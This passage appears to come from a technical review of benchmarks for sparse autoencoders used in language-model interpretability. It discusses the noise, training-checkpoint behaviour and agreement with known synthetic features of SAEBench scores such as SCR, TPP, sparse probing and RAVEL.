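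The frozen SAEs give another small test of whether the two kinds of score agree. Korznikov and colleagues scored six versions of each design at layer 12 of Gemma, including both kinds of random start. Kendall's tau between sparse probing and causal editing, calculated from their published averages, is 0.2 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Six versions are too few for a firm estimate, but a low value is expected if the two tests depend on different halves of the SAE.

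Random baselines can also change a ranking, because their scores depend on settings such as sparsity. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE reaches 0.78 on causal editing at an L0 of 320, while trained ones score 0.72 to 0.74 at an L0 of 160 or more, so a ranking by raw score would put the soft-frozen SAE first. If two scores both rise with L0 because their random baselines do, they will agree across SAEs even if neither measures what training added. A better comparison would subtract the score of a frozen baseline with the same width, layer and L0 before computing correlations. Wang and colleagues' 90 SAEs could be used to test this.

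Supervised methods also need controls. Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible featurizers can find an algorithm even in a random model. Christopher Potts, who helped develop DAS and AxBench, writes in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) that his group has compared DAS with random baselines since its earliest work on the method. He reports that the structure DAS finds in random networks doesn't generalise meaningfully to new cases, so he recommends testing on new cases as the best protection. This isn't possible if the training data already includes every relevant case. On MIB's version of RAVEL, DAS beat random directions by a wider margin than SAE features did, so its lead there is harder to attribute to chance.

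## Checks against known features, repeated seeds and training checkpoints

A trustworthy benchmark score should separate trained methods from random ones, stay about the same when someone repeats the measurement, and rise as a method gets closer to the truth. In May 2026, David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, tested six of its scores for the last two properties in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. He concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs, and that most of the other scores are noisier than researchers assume.

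The other four scores are RAVEL, autointerpretability, the original sparse probing test and its newer version, sae-probes.

### The same SAE scored five times

To measure noise, Chanin scored one published SAE five times, changing only the random seed. The SAE comes from Gemma Scope and has about 65,000 latents. Because the SAE stays the same, any spread in the results comes from the scoring. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it gives this spread as a share of the average score.

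| Score | Coefficient of variation | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.2% | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL (disentangle) | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
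| SCR, 500 latents removed | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must be, if each has been scored once, before the gap is unlikely to be noise. With $s$ as the standard deviation, the threshold is

$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. The factor $t_{0.025,\,4}$, about 2.78, sets the confidence level at 95 percent and accounts for estimating $s$ from only five runs.

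Suppose two SAEs get TPP scores of 0.10 and 0.15 when 50 latents are removed. The gap of 0.05 is below the threshold of 0.083, so these scores can't show which SAE is better. With 10 latents removed, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, the threshold is about 0.04, which is higher than the SAE's average score of 0.025.

Repeating the measurement helps. If a researcher scores each SAE five times and compares the averages, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about $1.46\,s$, or 0.03 in this example, so a gap of 0.05 would count. (The paper gives a multiplier of 1.0 for five runs, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

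### Scores that fall as an SAE trains

Chanin also trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, each on 1.5 billion tokens, and scored 28 checkpoints of each. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents per token. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, autointerpretability and RAVEL's disentangle score all improved during training.

With 50 or more latents removed, SCR and TPP both got worse in all four SAEs after the first 100 million training tokens. With 10 removed, SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, but TPP rose in all four SAEs. Chanin's summary that TPP gets worse with training therefore holds only when 50 or more latents are removed.

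Chanin argues that a score that falls during training must reflect something other than quality. This is probably too strict, because training could make some properties of an SAE worse. Feature absorption, for example, might increase as an SAE learns to use fewer latents. That would fit the SCR results with 10 latents removed, which got worse only in BatchTopK SAEs, the design more prone to absorption. It is less convincing for the larger settings, where the Matryoshka SAEs got worse too.

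### Agreement among SAEBench's own scores

To measure how far the scores agree with one another, Chanin ranked the same four SAEs by each score and calculated Spearman's rho for every pair of scores, leaving out scores that varied more between checkpoints than between SAEs. The average was 0.44, which is moderate agreement, but some of it is between near-duplicates because the 30 remaining scores include the same tests at different settings.

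A second set contained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used. Among these, the average correlation was 0.08. Even the sparse probing scores with one latent and with ten were negatively correlated (−0.4). Each average comes from only four SAEs, so neither is precise, but the contrast between the two sets is plausible because scores can correlate well across SAEs with large differences and still correlate poorly when the differences are small.

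Chanin trained each of these four variants from three random seeds. For nine of the 34 scores, the best variant was different for every seed. These include SCR and TPP with 10 latents removed and sparse probing with one latent. On these scores, a researcher who trained each variant once could have reported any of three winners. If the best variant were picked at random for each seed, all three seeds would have different winners 37.5 percent of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores, so nine is no worse than chance.

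A more informative calculation splits each score's variation into parts due to the variant, the training seed and changes between checkpoints. The variant's share was clearly above chance for only seven scores: four basic measures such as reconstruction error, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL's disentangle score. For sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5 percent of the variation and the training seed for 71 percent.

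These results don't prove that the other scores are bad. The four variants might be almost equally good, in which case even a perfect score would not separate them. Finding out requires SAEs whose true quality is known.

### An artificial model with 16,384 known features

Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had built such a test in February 2026. *SynthSAEBench* replaces the language model with a program that generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$ in a space of 768 dimensions. To make an activation, the program chooses which features are active, gives each a strength $c_i$, and adds them up with a constant vector $b$:

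$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b$$

On average, 34 features are active at a time. A few features are common and most are rare, as with words in text. About two-thirds of all features belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as every golden retriever is a dog. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for real models presumably have too few latents as well.

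Two measures compare the trained SAE with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the similarity over the pairs. With $w_j$ as the direction of latent $j$, $L$ latents and $N$ features,

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

The F1 score tests whether latents activate at the right times, so it mainly evaluates the encoder, whereas MCC evaluates the decoder's directions. If a feature is active 120 times, its latent is active 100 times, and both are active together 80 times, the F1 score is $2 \times 80/(100 + 120)$, or 0.73.

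Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best on both measures, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88, but ordinary probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97. SAEs therefore trail supervised probes even when every concept is a single direction, which suggests that concepts that take other forms don't fully explain the poor results of SAEs on real models.

Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but did poorly on both measures of feature recovery. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best matches the part of the activation not yet explained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features less well. This is unusually clear evidence that an SAE's reconstruction can improve while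 its match to the true features gets worse.

The Matryoshka result is less general than it looks. The data has the kind of hierarchy the design is meant to handle, and nobody knows how much of that hierarchy real models have. In Korznikov and colleagues' simpler artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs recovered about as few features as BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Even in SynthSAEBench, plain SAEs with a sparsity penalty had the best MCC when feature strengths varied a lot.

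### Which scores track the truth

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven sparsities each. He also built a perfect SAE from the first 4,096 true features and wrote artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. A sparse probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether two features are active together. The table shows Spearman's rho between each score and the two measures of recovery.

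| Score | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
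| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing tracks MCC reasonably well, but it has a ceiling. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99 percent accuracy, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at its standard setting is unrelated to MCC and negatively related to F1. At larger settings TPP tracks MCC better, but the relationship is even stronger when the test uses features that the SAE is too small to cover, so it is unclear what TPP measures.

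With 10 latents removed, SCR tracks MCC about as well as sparse probing does, but it ranks the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On three variations of the artificial data, its correlation with MCC was 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10, although each figure comes from only five SAEs. With 50 or more latents removed, SAEs that recovered the features better tended to score worse.

One possible reason is that a good SAE needs few latents for each concept. If a single latent represents gender, removing ten latents also deletes up to nine others, which may carry information the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads gender over many latents loses less of that information. The problem would get worse as more latents are removed, which matches the results.

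The sparse probing result is also evidence about how faithfulness relates to utility, because MCC is about as direct a measure of faithfulness as an SAE can have, and detecting concepts is a practical task. MCC and sparse probing scores rank SAEs similarly, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87. But the concepts in these tasks are the true features themselves, or simple combinations of them, so some of the agreement comes from the design of the tasks. Real users may want to detect concepts that don't correspond to any feature of the model.

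### A decoder in the wrong order

In another test, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but got another latent's direction. This makes the SAE useless for changing a model's behaviour in an intended way, but its sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerpretability scores stayed the same because these tests never use the decoder. RAVEL's disentangle score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR fell from 0.21 to about zero.

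Chanin recommends sae-probes as the most reliable score he tested, but it is reliable only as a measure of what latents detect. Of the scores that depend on the decoder, RAVEL's disentangle score is by far the most repeatable. Nobody has checked it against known features, because it needs a language model that answers questions.

### SAEBench results that depended on SCR or TPP

Several findings from SAEBench and related papers relied partly on the two rejected scores. The table shows what remains without them.

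| Finding | Evidence from SCR or TPP | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs do better on tasks despite lower fidelity | Highest scores on both | Least absorption, best RAVEL scores, good sparse probing, best recovery of known features in SynthSAEBench |
| Wider SAEs separate concepts less well | Lower SCR in most designs; lower SCR and TPP in Gemma Scope | More absorption |
| Matryoshka SAEs improve with width | Higher SCR | Absorption gets only slightly worse |
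| Whitening improves task scores | Large gains for ReLU SAEs | Better sparse probing in ReLU and TopK SAEs |
| Fine-tuning a model around its SAE improves task scores | Small gains on both | A gain of 0.028 in sparse probing |

The checks weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs least, leaving three of the five scores on which Karvonen and colleagues found them best. The difference in absorption is especially large, about tenfold in Bussmann and colleagues' comparison with BatchTopK. Chanin didn't audit the absorption score, but a gap this large is unlikely to be noise. Bussmann and colleagues also found that the directions of Matryoshka latents overlap less, which suggests that fewer latents combine several concepts.

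Noise probably doesn't explain the Matryoshka lead on SCR either. Karvonen and colleagues removed 20 latents in their main results, where the smallest reliable difference is about 0.03. A lead of 30 to 40 percent would be larger than that for any score above about 0.1. They also found similar differences between designs when they removed anywhere from 5 to 50 latents. But a higher SCR score may not mean a better SAE. The same doubt applies to TPP, which is also noisy with 20 latents removed. Its smallest reliable difference is then about 0.06, which is larger than the average score of 0.045 for the SAE that Chanin tested.

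The claim that wider SAEs are worse at separating concepts now has much less support. Chanin's repeated measurements include two Gemma Scope SAEs, one with 16,000 latents and one with 65,000. With 10 latents removed, SCR was 0.287 for the smaller SAE and 0.174 for the larger. But sae-probes scores with one latent were 0.763 for both, and RAVEL's disentangle score was slightly higher for the larger SAE (0.706 against 0.696). This is only one pair of SAEs, and they may also differ in sparsity, but the more repeatable scores were about the same at both widths.

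SAEBench had already reported, in an appendix, that SAEs trained on a language model with random weights got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the real model. It warned against reading much into this, because classifiers start from a lower accuracy on a random model and the two scores aren't comparable.

### How noise lowers a rank correlation

Measurement error makes two scores appear to agree less than they do. Suppose two scores measure the same property, and each puts a given pair of SAEs in the right order 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Kendall's tau is then $2 \times 0.68 - 1 = 0.36$, although it would be 1 without measurement error.

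More generally, if the scores order a pair correctly with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the expected result is

$$\tau_{\text{observed}} = \tau_{\text{true}}\,(2p - 1)(2q - 1)$$

This matters for the tau of 0.298 that Wang and colleagues found between autointerpretability and steering across 90 SAEs. If each score ranked about 80 percent of SAE pairs correctly, the true tau would be $0.298/0.36$, or about 0.83. At about 95 percent, it would be 0.37. These percentages are hypothetical, and nobody has published the real ones. Wang and colleagues also described only 100 latents per SAE, whereas Chanin's noise estimate uses 1,000. With a tenth as many latents, the standard deviation should be about three times as large, or roughly 0.013.

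The formula assumes independent errors, but Wang and colleagues' two scores share any errors in the descriptions, which raises the correlation. Measurement error may therefore explain part of the weak agreement between the two scores, but how much is unknown. Scoring every SAE twice would help, because the agreement between the two runs would show how often noise reverses the ranking of a pair.

Noise may also explain some of the 0.08 among similar SAEs, because it most easily reverses small true differences. But randomness in training is not measurement error in this sense. If a lucky seed makes one SAE better than another, the better SAE should still rank higher on two good scores.

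### Limits of the audit and changes to SAEBench

The audit's training experiments use one language model and four SAEs per comparison, and only the Matryoshka variants have repeated training seeds. Those SAEs were trained on 300 million tokens, which may not have been enough. The noise thresholds come from one SAE, and standard deviations on other SAEs can differ by a factor of about two. The test against known features assumes that concepts are directions, and its settings for hierarchy and overlap are guesses about real models. Chanin also points out that passing all these checks wouldn't prove a score is right for a real language model.

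The evidence against TPP and the larger SCR settings is strong because separate tests agree. It is weaker for SCR with 10 or 20 latents removed, because that score still correlated positively with MCC on the main artificial data.

SAEBench's lead developers don't seem to have published a reply to the audit. The suite had started to change before the audit. Early versions of the software had only the original sparse probing test. Version 0.6.0, described in SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adds sae-probes but still includes SCR and TPP without any warning. SAEBench's advice to test designs at several sparsities gives some protection against noise, because a real improvement should usually appear at more than one.
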